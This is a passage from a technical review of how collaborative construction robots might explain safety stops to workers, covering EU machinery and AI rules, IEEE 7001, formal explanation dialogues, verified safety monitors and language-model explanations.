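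The main argument for the move is that manufacturers should not have to satisfy two overlapping laws for one machine. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, describe the result as a simpler system meant to keep an equivalent level of protection. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, presents the move as a way to give priority to sector-specific rules. Machinery inspectors and standards committees also know how robots injure people, which AI specialists may not.

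KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission that represents workplace safety in standardisation, describes the change as an amendment presented at short notice that long remained contentious. Recital 37 of the Omnibus itself describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them", which makes it harder to argue that the two laws overlapped so much that one had to give way. The replacement requirements are still to come. If the Commission is late, or Parliament or the Council objects, high-risk AI in machinery could be left without them after August 2028.

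Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace. This protection may not carry over, because the delegated act does not have to reflect Article 26 and the Machinery Regulation covers product design, not employers' conduct. The duty is only to tell workers that the system is in use, but that would at least give them a reason to ask how it works.

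The move has made little practical difference to explanations so far, because the same law postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in products until August 2028. The content of the delegated act matters more. The AI Act's requirements include record-keeping, human oversight and transparency towards the organisations that use a system. The Commission could extend the transparency requirement to the people working beside a robot, or require only that their employer be informed.

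Whether the new requirements will cover dialogue software depends on the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which the Omnibus also revised. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people. Under Recital 7, systems intended solely for user assistance do not fulfil a safety function. A manufacturer could describe an explanation system as solely user assistance and treat it as low-risk. But the system might still qualify as a safety component if wrongly telling a worker "yes, you can walk past" could lead to an injury.

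### IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021 is the engineering association IEEE's standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft and the reasoning behind it in *IEEE P7001*. Its definition of transparency requires information to be honest, relevant to the causes of a decision, and in a form meaningful to the person receiving it. This comes closer to requiring faithful explanations than anything in point 1.1.6(g).

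The draft distinguishes five groups of people: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has a scale from 0 to 5. For users of robots, the levels are:

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation |
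| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" in text or speech |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if … ?" |
| 5 | Not defined |

The levels for users are not cumulative, so a robot could answer questions about hypothetical situations but not about what it had just done. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics, though methods were emerging. They deliberately set the levels high to push designers beyond existing good practice.

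A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot that cannot explain anything could comply if it has a suitable manual. Winfield and colleagues warn that it would be misleading to say only that a system is compliant, and want its level stated for each group. They recommend an ethical risk assessment to decide which levels a system needs, and expect safety-critical systems to need higher ones.

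That leaves a lot of room for judgement. In one of their worked examples, a fictional company designs a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and decides against levels 3 and 4 because the robot has few behaviours and can indicate them with lights and sounds. The maker of the beam carrier might say the same about a robot that only lifts, carries and stops. But a steel beam in motion could crush someone, which a vacuum cleaner is unlikely to do.

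An assessor checks whether a system has the property required at each level. For level 3, the assessor checks that the robot has a function for explaining its last action, and the honesty requirement should rule out invented reasons. The levels do not set an acceptable error rate or require tests of whether users understand the answers. The drafters recognised that explanations can make people overconfident in a system, and they discussed whether turning a log into an explanation might introduce errors.

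### Questions that the rules leave open

The rules match the questions a worker might ask only in part.

| Question | Machinery Regulation (binding from 20 January 2027) | IEEE 7001 (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|
| "What will you do next?" | Covered for self-evolving machines, where relevant | No level of its own |
| "Why did you stop?" | Not expressly covered | Level 3 |
| "Why didn't you continue?" | Not expressly covered | No level of its own |
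| "What if I step back?" | Not expressly covered | Level 4 |

Even where a level exists, the match is imperfect. Level 4 covers what the robot would do, but a worker who asks "what if I step back?" may want to know whether it would be safe to stand there. The robot could truthfully answer that it would carry on lifting, without having detected that the new position is in the forklift's path.

Bystanders get less information than users under both sets of rules. In the draft of IEEE 7001, the levels for the public start with making clear that the machine is autonomous, then add warnings and information about the data it collects. Winfield and colleagues note that an alarm may be better than a spoken or written explanation when everyone nearby needs to know at once. Neither the regulation nor the draft's levels for users specify what a robot should do when it has told one worker that it is about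 to move and a second worker, who did not hear, walks up.

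## Formal models of explanation as a dialogue

The Machinery Regulation and IEEE 7001 leave designers to decide how a robot works out its answers. Several researchers have built formal models for this, which define what each side may ask, which replies are allowed and when the conversation ends. They can then prove that every conversation that follows these rules has certain properties, for example that it will end.

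### From printed reasoning to single questions

The first programs that explained themselves were expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to problems such as choosing a drug. MYCIN, a medical system from the 1970s, could explain why it needed a piece of data and how one goal led to another. *Explanation and dialogue* (Gilbert, 1989) describes how early systems showed users an edited version of the program's proof, which helped people debugging the rules but was of limited value to most users. *Explanation through Dialogue for Reasoning Systems* (Xu, 2023) adds that such explanations become hard to follow once a system has many rules and facts.

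People keep their explanations to one another short. Dennis and Oren (2022) point out in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* that the speaker skips what the listener probably knows, and that the listener can ask questions to steer the speaker towards a point of disagreement. A worker who can see that the robot has a firm grip on the beam does not need to hear about the grip.

### Agents with beliefs, goals and plans

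Dennis and Oren's dialogue explains BDI (belief-desire-intention) programs. A BDI program keeps a list of beliefs about the world and chooses plans to reach its goals. In their simplified version, each plan has conditions, changes to the beliefs and at most one action. The program repeatedly takes in new perceptions, selects the highest-priority plan whose conditions hold and carries it out. A trace records the beliefs, plan and action at every step.

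The two participants may have different versions of this trace, and they use the dialogue to find where the versions diverge. If the worker asks why the robot did something, the robot names the plan behind the action. If the worker asks why it chose that plan, it names the beliefs that met the plan's conditions. If the worker questions a belief, it names the perception or earlier plan that produced it. If the worker asks why the robot did not do something, the robot asks why the worker expected it.

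In one example, a rover stays at a waypoint instead of driving on, and the human asks why. Both agree that the rover had reached the waypoint and still had the goal of moving on. The human believes the terrain has been safe since time step 6, but the rover perceived at step 15 that it was no longer safe. The dialogue ends with this perception because it came from outside the program, so nothing within the program explains it further.

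In another example, a robot inspects barrels when the human expected it to inspect a wall. The human thought that walls had priority, but the robot's program ranked the two tasks equally. Once the human states this priority, the robot can identify the disagreement, but the human cannot, because the formal dialogue has no step in which the robot tells the human what it has found. Dennis and Oren prove only that at least one participant will be able to identify the disagreement, and on a building site the worker would need to be able to do so.

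Dennis and Oren also prove that a reply is always available and that every dialogue ends, because the answers lead back through earlier time steps to step zero. If the two traces contain different actions, some dialogue will uncover the cause: a perception, a plan that one side lacks or a difference in priority. A participant who accepts a disputed answer too early can still miss the cause, so Dennis and Oren recommend asking "why?" at every point of disagreement, which a worker in a hurry may not do.

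Dennis and Oren did not test the dialogue with people. Two programs held the conversations, one of them labelled "human", and many of the conversations contained digressions that looked redundant. Dennis and Oren chose the published examples because those made sense to a reader. Two later projects, Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* and *AgentSpeaX Explain Actually*, derive explanations from the traces of programs written in established BDI languages.

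### Facts, rules and proof trees

Xu, Collenette and colleagues (2023), in *Dialogue Explanations for Rule-Based AI Systems*, designed a similar dialogue for programs that reason with rules. Each participant has a set of facts and a set of rules, and each rule has the form:

label: conditions → conclusion

A participant may draw the conclusion when all the conditions hold. A negative condition, such as "the view is not obstructed", holds if the participant cannot prove the opposite. Logicians call this convention negation as failure.

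The convention could be dangerous in a robot. A robot allowed to move whenever it could not prove that a person was present would start moving even with its scanner blocked. Its rules must therefore treat a blocked view as a reason to stop.

A proof tree shows how a participant reached a conclusion. The conclusion is at the root, and branches connect it to the statements that support it. Each statement's label is the name of the rule that produced it, "initial" if it was a fact from the start, or "unprovable".

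A participant who is asked "why?" about a statement explains only one step of their reasoning. They reply that the statement is an initial fact, or they give the last rule they used to derive it and that rule's conditions. The other participant can then ask about any condition they do not accept.

"Why not?" is harder to answer, because a failed proof may yield only a single node labelled "unprovable". The participant who was asked therefore asks in return, "Why do you believe it?", and can then check the other's reasoning for a step they reject. Each participant records the beliefs, disbeliefs, facts and rules that the other has revealed. The dialogue ends when one of them identifies a fact or rule that only one of them has.

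### A worked example

Suppose that a worker and the beam-carrying robot share two rules:

- R1: the beam is secure, and the view is not obstructed → the robot may lift
- R2: a forklift is in front of the scanner → the view is obstructed

The worker and the robot both know that the beam is secure, but only the robot knows that a forklift is in front of the scanner. So the worker concludes that the robot may lift the beam, while the robot concludes that it may not.

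The worker asks why the robot does not believe that it may lift. The robot asks why the worker believes that it may, and the worker cites R1. The robot accepts that the beam is secure but can prove that the view is obstructed, so it asks why the worker does not believe this. The worker has no proof of it and asks why the robot believes it. The robot cites R2. When the worker asks about the forklift, the robot replies that this is an initial fact. The worker does not have that fact, so the dialogue ends with the difference between them identified.

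This exchange takes nine statements. A screen reading "forklift in front of scanner" would have given the worker the same information at a glance. The dialogue is more useful when the source of the disagreement could be anything, for example if the worker had never heard of R2.

A robot can also answer "why not?" directly. In Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues' *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (2019), a robot goes shopping for two items but can afford only one. When the user asks why it did not leave with both, it replies that this would have broken a more important rule, the one against stealing. It can also reply that an alternative was impossible or that the question rests on a false premise. The user does not have to set out their own reasoning, but the method assumes that the outcome of every action is certain. A robot using the 2026 framework for safety decisions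 also answers "why not?" directly.

### Why the dialogue finds a difference

Xu, Collenette and colleagues prove that their dialogue always ends, because the proof trees contain a finite number of statements and no participant may ask the same question twice. They also prove that some participant always has a legal statement to make until one of them has named a difference in facts or rules. The dialogue therefore always ends with such a difference being named.

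The underlying idea is that two participants who reason correctly from the same facts and rules will reach the same conclusions. If they disagree about a conclusion that follows from a shared rule, they must also disagree about at least one of that rule's conditions. Following the disagreement from condition to condition eventually leads to a fact or rule that only one of them has.

The proofs assume that the rules are not circular and that both participants reason without mistakes. They guarantee that the dialogue will find one difference, but not all of them, so it could end once it reaches the forklift even if a person were also standing too close to the beam. The framework does not check whether removing a difference would change the conclusion. Xu, Collenette and colleagues leave such "what if" questions to future work.

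### A user study with Covid rules

To test the dialogue, they built a program that gave advice on Covid-19 restrictions, such as whether two people could meet. The 24 volunteers were staff and students from the University of Manchester's computer science department. Each worked through two of six scenarios in which their facts or rules differed from the program's. The volunteers saw a proof tree in one scenario and used the dialogue in the other, then described the difference in their own words.

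Of the 24 participants, 20 (83.3%) preferred the dialogue and 18 (75%) found it easy. The number who correctly identified the difference depended on what the tree contained:

| Tree in the scenario | Correct with the tree | Correct with the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| A single node labelled "unprovable" (two scenarios) | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 6 to 18 nodes (four scenarios) | 15 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

The dialogue clearly helped only where the tree contained no useful information. When the tree was informative, people did equally well with either, though most preferred the dialogue. The study therefore supports dialogue over no explanation, but not over a good written one. Participants found the dialogue easier than the largest tree, rating it 3 out of 4 compared with 1.5, but only four people used each.

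*Dialogue-Based Explanations of Reasoning in Rule-based Systems*, a shorter account of the study by Xu, Collenette and colleagues, reports that all the trees were fewer than ten levels deep. The participants were used to logic and computers, and none of them stood beside a machine that might start moving. They also had help that a worker would lack, because the program stored the rules the researchers had given them and offered these rules as a menu of possible answers.

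### Correcting the user's model

In model reconciliation, a robot explains its plan by correcting the user's understanding of the task. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) consider a planner that has found the lowest-cost plan according to its own model, which contains the starting situation, the goal, and each action's requirements, effects and cost. A user with a different model may think another plan would be better.

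The planner looks for corrections that make its plan the best one in the user's model too. A complete explanation satisfies:

C(π, M′) ≤ C(π′, M′) for every possible plan π′

Here π is the robot's plan, M′ is the user's model after the corrections, and C is the cost of a plan in that model. The planner tests corrections until it finds the smallest set that meets this condition.

The Fetch robot has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. A user who does not know this will regard tucking in the arm as a wasted step. The smallest correction to the user's model is that moving requires a tucked arm, which is enough to justify the plan. But the user has not learned that the torso must be down, and might later try to move the robot with its torso raised. The shortest explanation of a plan can therefore leave out something that matters for safety. The planner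 could instead list every difference between its model and the user's, but the list might be too long to take in.

A later correction can also make the robot's plan look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer type of explanation that remains valid whatever else the user learns about the robot's model. The textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still defines explanation as model reconciliation. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), a user's question instead adds a constraint to the planning problem. For example, the question "Why didn't you lift the beam first?" would make the planner look for a plan that begins with lifting the beam.

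Model reconciliation assumes that the planner knows the user's model and that the user can plan as well as the planner. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), an empirical follow-up with the same main title, tested the method in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. The 27 participants judged whether a robot's route was the best one, using maps that might be out of date. After the robot pointed out differences between its map and theirs, most judged the route correctly.

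About a third of the time, participants asked for an explanation even when the route was the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the effort of working out the best route. People may need help with the reasoning even when they have all the facts. Most participants also reported that their trust in the robot had grown, but every route in the study was passable, so the result does not show whether they would have noticed an impassable one.

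### Explanations that the user can dispute

In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2024) let the user argue with the robot. They object that model reconciliation usually relies on an assumed user model and a single explanation. In their dialogue, the user can query a claim, and the robot supports it with an argument, which is a minimal set of consistent statements that prove the claim. Either side can refute the other with a counterargument. The user ends the dialogue with "understand" rather than "agree".

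For one formal model, there is a proof that every dialogue ends and that, once the user has taken in the robot's arguments, the robot's decision follows from the user's picture of what the robot knows. Helping the user form that picture is a sensible goal for a safety dialogue, because a worker can understand why the robot thinks an area is empty while seeing that it is not. But the dialogues can be long. In one simulation with about 4,000 logical statements, the two programs exchanged 109 moves, far more than a worker would tolerate while standing beside a suspended beam.

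*Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2021) provides templates for arguments about an action, a state, a goal or a whole plan. For example, the planner justifies an action by arguing that the action's preconditions hold in the current state. The user can challenge this with a set of critical questions, but an objection succeeds only if the planning model supports it. A worker who correctly objected that the path was blocked would lose the argument if the model listed the path as clear.

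A robot's own facts may also conflict, for example if a camera detects a person and a scanner does not. *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation* (Ho and Schlobach, 2025) handles such conflicts by considering every consistent set of statements to which no other statement can be added without contradiction. A conclusion is "possible" if it follows from at least one of these sets and "plausible" if it follows from all of them. In the camera example, "the area is clear" would be only possible, so the robot should not tell a worker to walk through on that basis.

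### Facts that change and beliefs that workers cannot state

These models treat facts as either true or false, whereas a robot measures distances and speeds with some error. A worker standing 1.49 metres away may be too close, while one standing 1.51 metres away may be far enough. The worker is unlikely to have a belief about the distance that is precise enough for the dialogue to compare with the robot's.

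The facts also have to stay the same during the dialogue. If the forklift drove away partway through the worked example, the worker's record of what the robot believes would be out of date. Dennis and Oren avoid part of this problem by attaching a time to every belief, so their dialogue can explain a past stop correctly even if the situation has changed. The worker would still need a separate warning that the robot was about to move. A designer could hold the robot still until the conversation ended, but other people and vehicles would keep moving.

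The proofs of Xu, Collenette and colleagues also assume that users can state their facts and rules. A worker may feel that the robot should have carried on but be unable to say why. If the worker picks the wrong rule from a menu, the robot's record of what the worker believes becomes false, and the guarantee no longer holds. A language model could translate ordinary speech into formal statements, but the proofs would not cover its translation errors.

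Even a perfect dialogue of this kind compares only what the two participants believe. If neither knows that a colleague is crouching behind the beam, they may agree that the robot can lift it and have no disagreement to investigate.

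## Answers read directly from the safety controller

In the 2026 framework of Xu and colleagues, the robot answers directly from the data its safety controller used to make the decision, so an answer can only be as accurate as that data. Unlike the formal dialogues, the framework does not require the worker to state any beliefs.

### What the robot stores

The controller works from a safety state with four parts: the human, the robot, the environment and fixed parameters. In the beam example, the human part includes the worker's distance, and the environment part includes visibility confidence, a score for how well the robot can see its surroundings. The fixed parameters are limits, such as a stop distance of 1.5 metres and a minimum visibility confidence of 0.6.

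The controller allows an action only if every constraint holds. In simplified notation:

allowed(a, s, p) = C₁(a, s, p) and C₂(a, s, p) and … and Cₙ(a, s, p)

Here a is the proposed action, s is the current situation, p is the set of fixed parameters, and each C is a constraint.

For the forklift, the decision trace would record the visibility confidence of 0.52, the minimum of 0.6, the failed constraint and the action the controller chose instead. A separate dialogue memory tracks the conversation so that the robot can interpret a follow-up such as "and what if it drives off?"

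It is sensible to keep the robot's record of the conversation separate from its safety state. If a worker says that nobody is behind the robot, the robot may need to remember this to interpret the next question. But if the remark entered the safety state, the controller would treat the worker's opinion as a sensor reading.

### Three questions about the forklift

After the forklift has crossed in front of the beam carrier, the worker may ask, "Why did you stop?" The trace entry shows that visibility was too low, but its numbers mean little to most people. A useful answer would be "I can't see well enough because something is blocking my sensors."

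For "Why didn't you continue lifting?", the robot also names visibility as the obstacle, because lifting requires a confidence of at least 0.6.

The software answers "What if the forklift moves?" by rerunning the check with a higher visibility score and the same fixed parameters. A worker can therefore ask what would happen with a clearer view but cannot persuade the robot to accept a score of 0.5.

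In the example with a score of 0.52, the robot slows down, but the framework's list of responses pairs low visibility with a pause. The difference matters to a worker because a slow beam can still crush a hand. The inconsistency is also a reason for the robot to answer from the trace, which records what it actually did, rather than from its list of rules.

Xu and colleagues used hand-written rules to produce the trace in their simulated scenario, so no real sensor measured the 0.52. They did not run a user study. The scenario shows that the software's parts can work together, but not how often the answers would be right on a building site or what workers would do after hearing them.

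### Two constraints at once

Suppose the forklift is blocking the view and the worker is also standing 1.2 metres away, inside the 1.5-metre stop distance, so two constraints now fail. Assume the controller stops the robot if someone is too close, pauses it if visibility is low, and chooses the stop if both apply.

| Situation | Distance (minimum 1.5 m) | Visibility (minimum 0.6) | Robot's response |
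|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.2 m: fails | 0.52: fails | Stop |
| Worker steps back | 1.7 m: holds | 0.52: fails | Pause |
| Forklift leaves | 1.2 m: fails | 0.85: holds | Stop |
| Worker steps back and forklift leaves | 1.7 m: holds | 0.85: holds | Carry on |

If the worker asks "What if I step back?", the software must recheck every constraint. If it rechecked only the distance, it would answer "I would carry on", because 1.7 metres is more than 1.5, but the robot would still pause. The worker would step back, see no change and perhaps walk up to the robot to find out what was wrong.

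The real controller would still check both constraints, so the wrong answer would not make the beam move. The danger comes from what the worker does after the answer turns out to be wrong.

"Why did you stop?" also becomes harder to answer when a worker and a forklift would each have stopped the robot on their own. A common test for a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it. The robot would still have stopped if only the worker had stood further away, or if only the forklift had been elsewhere, so neither counts as a cause by this test. Software that tried one change at a time would therefore find no reason for the stop.

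*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes a search that can handle this. The search is for robots controlled by a behaviour tree, a branching structure of checks and actions that the robot works through in a fixed order. The software first looks for a single change that would have produced the behaviour the user expected. If it finds none, it tries pairs of changes, then larger combinations up to a set limit. In the beam example, no single change would let the robot carry on, so the software would report distance and visibility together.

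The answer depends on which alternative the worker has in mind. If the worker asks "Why did you stop instead of pausing?", the robot needs to name only one change, because the stop would become a pause if the worker stepped back. If the worker asks only "Why did you stop?", without specifying an alternative, the safest default is probably to name every constraint that prevents the robot from carrying on.

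Love and colleagues tested their search by changing one variable at the start of a simulated run. If this changed the robot's behaviour, they asked the software why and checked whether its answer listed the changed variable as a reason. It did in all 687 such runs with randomly generated behaviour trees, and in all 196 with a simulated robot that led a memory exercise. Answers in the memory exercise took half a second on average and 1.3 seconds at most.

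These are strong results for finding a single cause, but they are weaker evidence for the two-constraint case because every test changed only one variable. In the memory exercise, the search also returned an average of almost ten explanations per question, and sometimes as many as 37. A worker beside a steel beam needs one or two, so the software would need a way to choose among them without leaving out a constraint that still restricts the robot.

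### Changes that affect each other

The table assumes that stepping back changes only the distance. On a real site it might also change visibility, for example if the worker was standing in front of a sensor or steps behind a stack of pipes. A "what if" check that moves the worker but leaves visibility at 0.52 could therefore be wrong even if it tests every constraint.

The software of Love and colleagues uses a causal model of which variables influence which others, so a change to the worker's position can affect visibility and then the robot's decision. The designers have to supply the links between variables in the robot's surroundings. If they leave out the link between position and visibility, the software will miss any explanation that depends on it. The method also assumes that the same situation always leads to the same result, which is a poor description of a dusty site with noisy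 sensors.

According to the review *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a counterfactual explanation in robotics should describe a state and an action that are both physically possible. "If you were two metres further back" is useless to a worker with a wall behind them. "If visibility confidence were 0.6" is little more useful, because nobody can adjust a score by hand. "If the forklift moved" is more useful, because the forklift can move and the worker can ask the driver to move it.

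A worker may ask what would happen if they stood on the far side of the robot. That position may satisfy every constraint even if the route to it passes under the beam. To answer safely, the software would have to check positions along the route, or at least make clear that it has checked only the end point.

### Faithful to the controller, true of the world

An explanation drawn from the trace can accurately describe the controller's decision but still be wrong about the world, for example when a scanner mistakes a plastic sheet for a person.

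An answer read directly from the safety controller repeats any mistake the controller has made, and a self-driving car accident in 2023 shows how serious such a mistake can be. According to a recall filing published by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise self-driving car, which braked hard but still hit the person. The car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and ordered the car to pull over instead of staying where it was, which dragged the person forward. If someone had asked the car why it was pulling over, "because of a side impact" would have been a faithful answer, but it would have hidden the most important fact, that the car was dragging a person.

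Visibility confidence can have the same problem, depending on how the robot calculates it. The robot could take it from an object detector, which searches an image for something named in words and gives each match a confidence score. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) tested whether these scores fall when other objects hide the target. In simulated scenes, adding groceries between the camera and a target such as a soup can reduced the share of scenes in which the target was visible from 100% to 12%, but the average confidence of the detector Grounding DINO stayed at about 0.40.

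The detector was finding similar objects in front of the target. Two other detectors did better because their scores partly followed the target's visibility, but they also lost track of it when it was heavily hidden. The controlled tests by He used groceries and household objects, not people, and did not involve safety-rated scanners. Still, a robot with such a detector might report a clear view of "a worker" because it could see one person, even if a second was hidden behind them.

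High detection confidence also does not mean that the danger is low. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), detection confidence accounted for 9.1% of the variation in a risk score, compared with 36.8% for the distance to the nearest obstacle. The robots detected people with an average confidence of 0.87 at an average distance of only 0.91 metres, and their confidence was high because the people were close. A robot should therefore not present high detection confidence as evidence of safety.

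Careful wording can help a worker notice a mistake. If the robot says "My scanner detects something 1.2 metres away on my left", the worker can look there and check, whereas "You are too close" sounds like a fact about the worker and gives them nothing to check.

The worker might then want to correct the robot. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users correct a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. If the robot explains that it cannot open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the software changes its record. If the robot has failed to detect an object, the software can suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that doesn't work, it adds the object to the robot's model of the world. In tests on a simulated copy of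 the robot, the system's recovery suggestions were right 78% of the time.

This makes sense when a robot refuses to pick up a mug, but letting a worker overwrite a safety scanner in the same way would be dangerous, because the worker may not be able to see behind the beam either. A safer design would treat corrections unequally. "There is someone behind you" could make the robot stop at once, whereas "there is nobody there" could only prompt it to scan again or call a supervisor.

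### How long an answer stays true

A "what if" answer can go out of date while the robot is speaking. "I would still be paused, because a forklift is blocking my view" takes about three seconds to say, and a forklift moving at 2 metres per second travels 6 metres in that time.

In the two-constraint case, this could make a correct answer hazardous. Suppose the worker asks "What if I step back?" and the robot replies that it would still be paused. The worker takes this to mean that the beam will stay where it is, steps back to 1.7 metres and bends down to pick up a tool beside the robot's route. When the forklift leaves, both constraints are satisfied, and the robot starts moving again unless the installation requires a manual reset.

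The answer would have been safer if it had included the condition for moving: "I would stay paused until the forklift leaves, then start again." The software could also monitor the values used in its last answer and warn the worker when one of them changed. The controller would have to delay the movement long enough for the worker to act on the warning.

Explanations can also go out of date almost immediately when a value is close to a limit. For example, if visibility confidence fluctuates between 0.59 and 0.61, the robot may pause and resume repeatedly. Like the separation formula in the robot standard, answers to "what if" questions need a margin for measurement errors, so "take two big steps back" would be better than "move back 31 centimetres".

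### An invitation to come closer

Later in Xu and colleagues' example, the robot proposes a different mode of working and invites the worker to come "within one meter". The worker agrees by saying "Do it". But the framework's sample stop distance is 1.5 metres, and under that limit a worker who came that close would trigger another stop.

The two distances can both be right if they belong to different modes. The new mode would need its own limits, such as a lower speed or a cap on contact force, and the robot would have to apply them before inviting anyone closer. The designers would also have to specify what the one metre is measured from, because a person one metre from the arm could already be touching the end of the beam.

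The safety parameters stay fixed when a worker asks "what if?", but a change of mode may replace them with others. The dialogue can therefore lead to a shorter permitted distance, even though questions themselves cannot loosen the limits. This is acceptable only if engineers have assessed both modes and the change between them.

If the forklift is still in the way, the robot would be asking a person to come closer while it cannot see well. It would have to explain why this is safe in the new mode, for example because a different sensor covers the space around the arm. "I have switched to a slower mode" would not give the worker enough information to judge whether it is safe to approach.

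The trace should record the mode and the limits that applied in it. Otherwise, the robot might use the wrong distance when answering a later question such as "Why did you let me stand there?"

### A monitor with machine-checked proofs

All these answers depend on the controller following its own rules. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) shows how to prove that a simple safety monitor does so. The monitor is written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also express proofs about a program and check every step. The proofs apply directly to the code that runs. Engineers often verify a model of a program instead and then write the program separately, which can introduce errors.

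The monitor's four limits are a warning distance, a stop distance, a maximum speed and a maximum force. It receives the current distance, speed and force, the robot's mode, whether a person is present, and whether there is an emergency signal. It first uses the distance to rate the risk as safe, warning or danger. Additional violations can raise this rating but never lower it. Excessive speed raises it to at least warning, excessive force to at least danger, and an emergency signal to emergency.

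Each rating permits certain actions. A warning, for example, permits the robot to slow down or stop but not to continue normally. The monitor always chooses the mildest permitted action. Rashid proves three main theorems, which hold for every combination of limits and inputs:

- The monitor's action is always one that the policy permits for the current risk rating.
- The robot continues without restriction only if the rating is safe.
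- No permitted action would be milder than the one the monitor chooses.

The proofs are fairly simple because the last step assigns one action to each of four ratings. They are useful because they cover every possible input, which testing cannot do. Rashid also ran the monitor on seven example states and proved that it gives the expected result for each.

| State | Situation | Risk rating | Action |
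|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Nobody present | Safe | Continue |
| S2 | Person at a safe distance | Safe | Continue |
| S3 | Person within the warning distance | Warning | Reduce speed |
| S4 | Robot moving too fast | Warning | Reduce speed |
| S5 | Person within the stop distance | Danger | Protective stop |
| S6 | Too much force | Danger | Protective stop |
| S7 | Emergency signal | Emergency | Emergency stop |

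The three theorems do not show that the limits are sensible. If an engineer typed a stop distance of 0.15 metres instead of 1.5, the monitor would still satisfy them. Rashid leaves the choice of limits to whoever builds the installation.

The proofs also take the inputs as given. The monitor has no input for visibility, so it could not represent the forklift example without an extension. If the forklift hid the worker and the sensors reported that nobody was present, the monitor would treat the situation like S1 and let the robot continue, and every theorem would still be true. Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot or to live sensors.

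### From a proved decision to a spoken answer

LeanSafeHRC outputs a risk rating and an action, but not the cause. For example, S5 and S6 both produce "danger" and "protective stop", although in one a person is too close and in the other the force is too high. A dialogue program that received only this output could not tell a worker whether stepping back would help.

The program could work out the cause by comparing each of the monitor's inputs with its limit, but that comparison would be new software that the existing theorems do not cover. An error there could make the robot report the distance as the cause of a stop that the force had triggered, even if the proved monitor worked correctly.

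Such an error is more likely when a state breaks several limits at once. Each hazardous state in the table breaks only one. If a person is too close and the force is also too high, the rating is danger, and it remains danger after the person steps back. Since the rating stays the same, the explanation has to come from another source.

A developer could also prove properties of the explanation in Lean. One theorem might establish that every reason the robot gives corresponds to a broken limit. A second would be needed to show that the robot mentions every broken limit, because software that mentioned only the distance in the two-constraint case would satisfy the first.

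This approach suits "what if" questions well, because the monitor can run on an imagined situation just as it does on a real one. To ensure that the answer matches the monitor, the developer would have to prove that the robot says "I would carry on" only when the monitor returns "continue" for the imagined situation with the same limits.

The answer might still not match what the robot does. The monitor rates each state regardless of what came before. Suppose the stop distance is 1.5 metres, the warning distance is 2 metres, and a worker moves from 1.2 to 1.7 metres away. The monitor's action changes from a protective stop to reduced speed, so the answer to "What if I step back?" would be "I would move slowly". But in an installation with a restart interlock, the robot would stand still until someone reset it. In the forklift example, the framework of Xu and colleagues would give a third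 answer, that the robot would pause, because the framework also checks visibility. The dialogue software therefore has to account for everything that can keep the robot still or start it moving, including parts of the installation outside the monitor.

The last step is to put the result into words. If the system uses a small set of fixed sentences, a developer could prove that each one is matched to the right result. People could then test whether workers understand "paused" to mean that the robot may start again by itself, since a proof can't show this. But fixed sentences answer only the questions the developer expected, and workers may phrase their questions in many other ways.

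## Robots that explain themselves with language models

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can interpret almost any wording of a question and phrase an answer to suit it. It can also produce fluent but false answers, so most designs give the model facts from the robot and instruct it to use only those.

### From robot logs to a spoken answer

Robots that explain themselves with language models usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation, as *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) explains. Software searches a database of the robot's logs for entries relevant to a question, and a language model summarises them.

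Suppose a worker asks the beam carrier, "Why did you stop?" Speech recognition turns the question into text, and a search picks out relevant log entries, such as the low visibility score and the stop that followed. The software combines these entries with a description of the robot, the conversation so far and the question to form a prompt, the text that the language model receives. The model writes an answer, and a speech program reads it aloud. Because the prompt includes the earlier conversation, the worker can follow up with "And when will you move again?"

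The software in Xu and colleagues' controller-grounded framework looks up the constraint that triggered the stop, whereas a language model working from the robot's logs may have to infer the cause from a mixture of entries. If the robot never logged the cause, or the search missed it, the model's explanation can only be a guess or a statement that the cause is unknown.

Logs also don't contain the answer to "What if I step back?", because they record only what has happened. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an assistant that can run other programs as well as search data, because it could not answer questions that compare plans by searching alone. To answer a safety question, the language model would have to rerun the safety check, as Xu and colleagues' framework does.

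### Facts from an ontology

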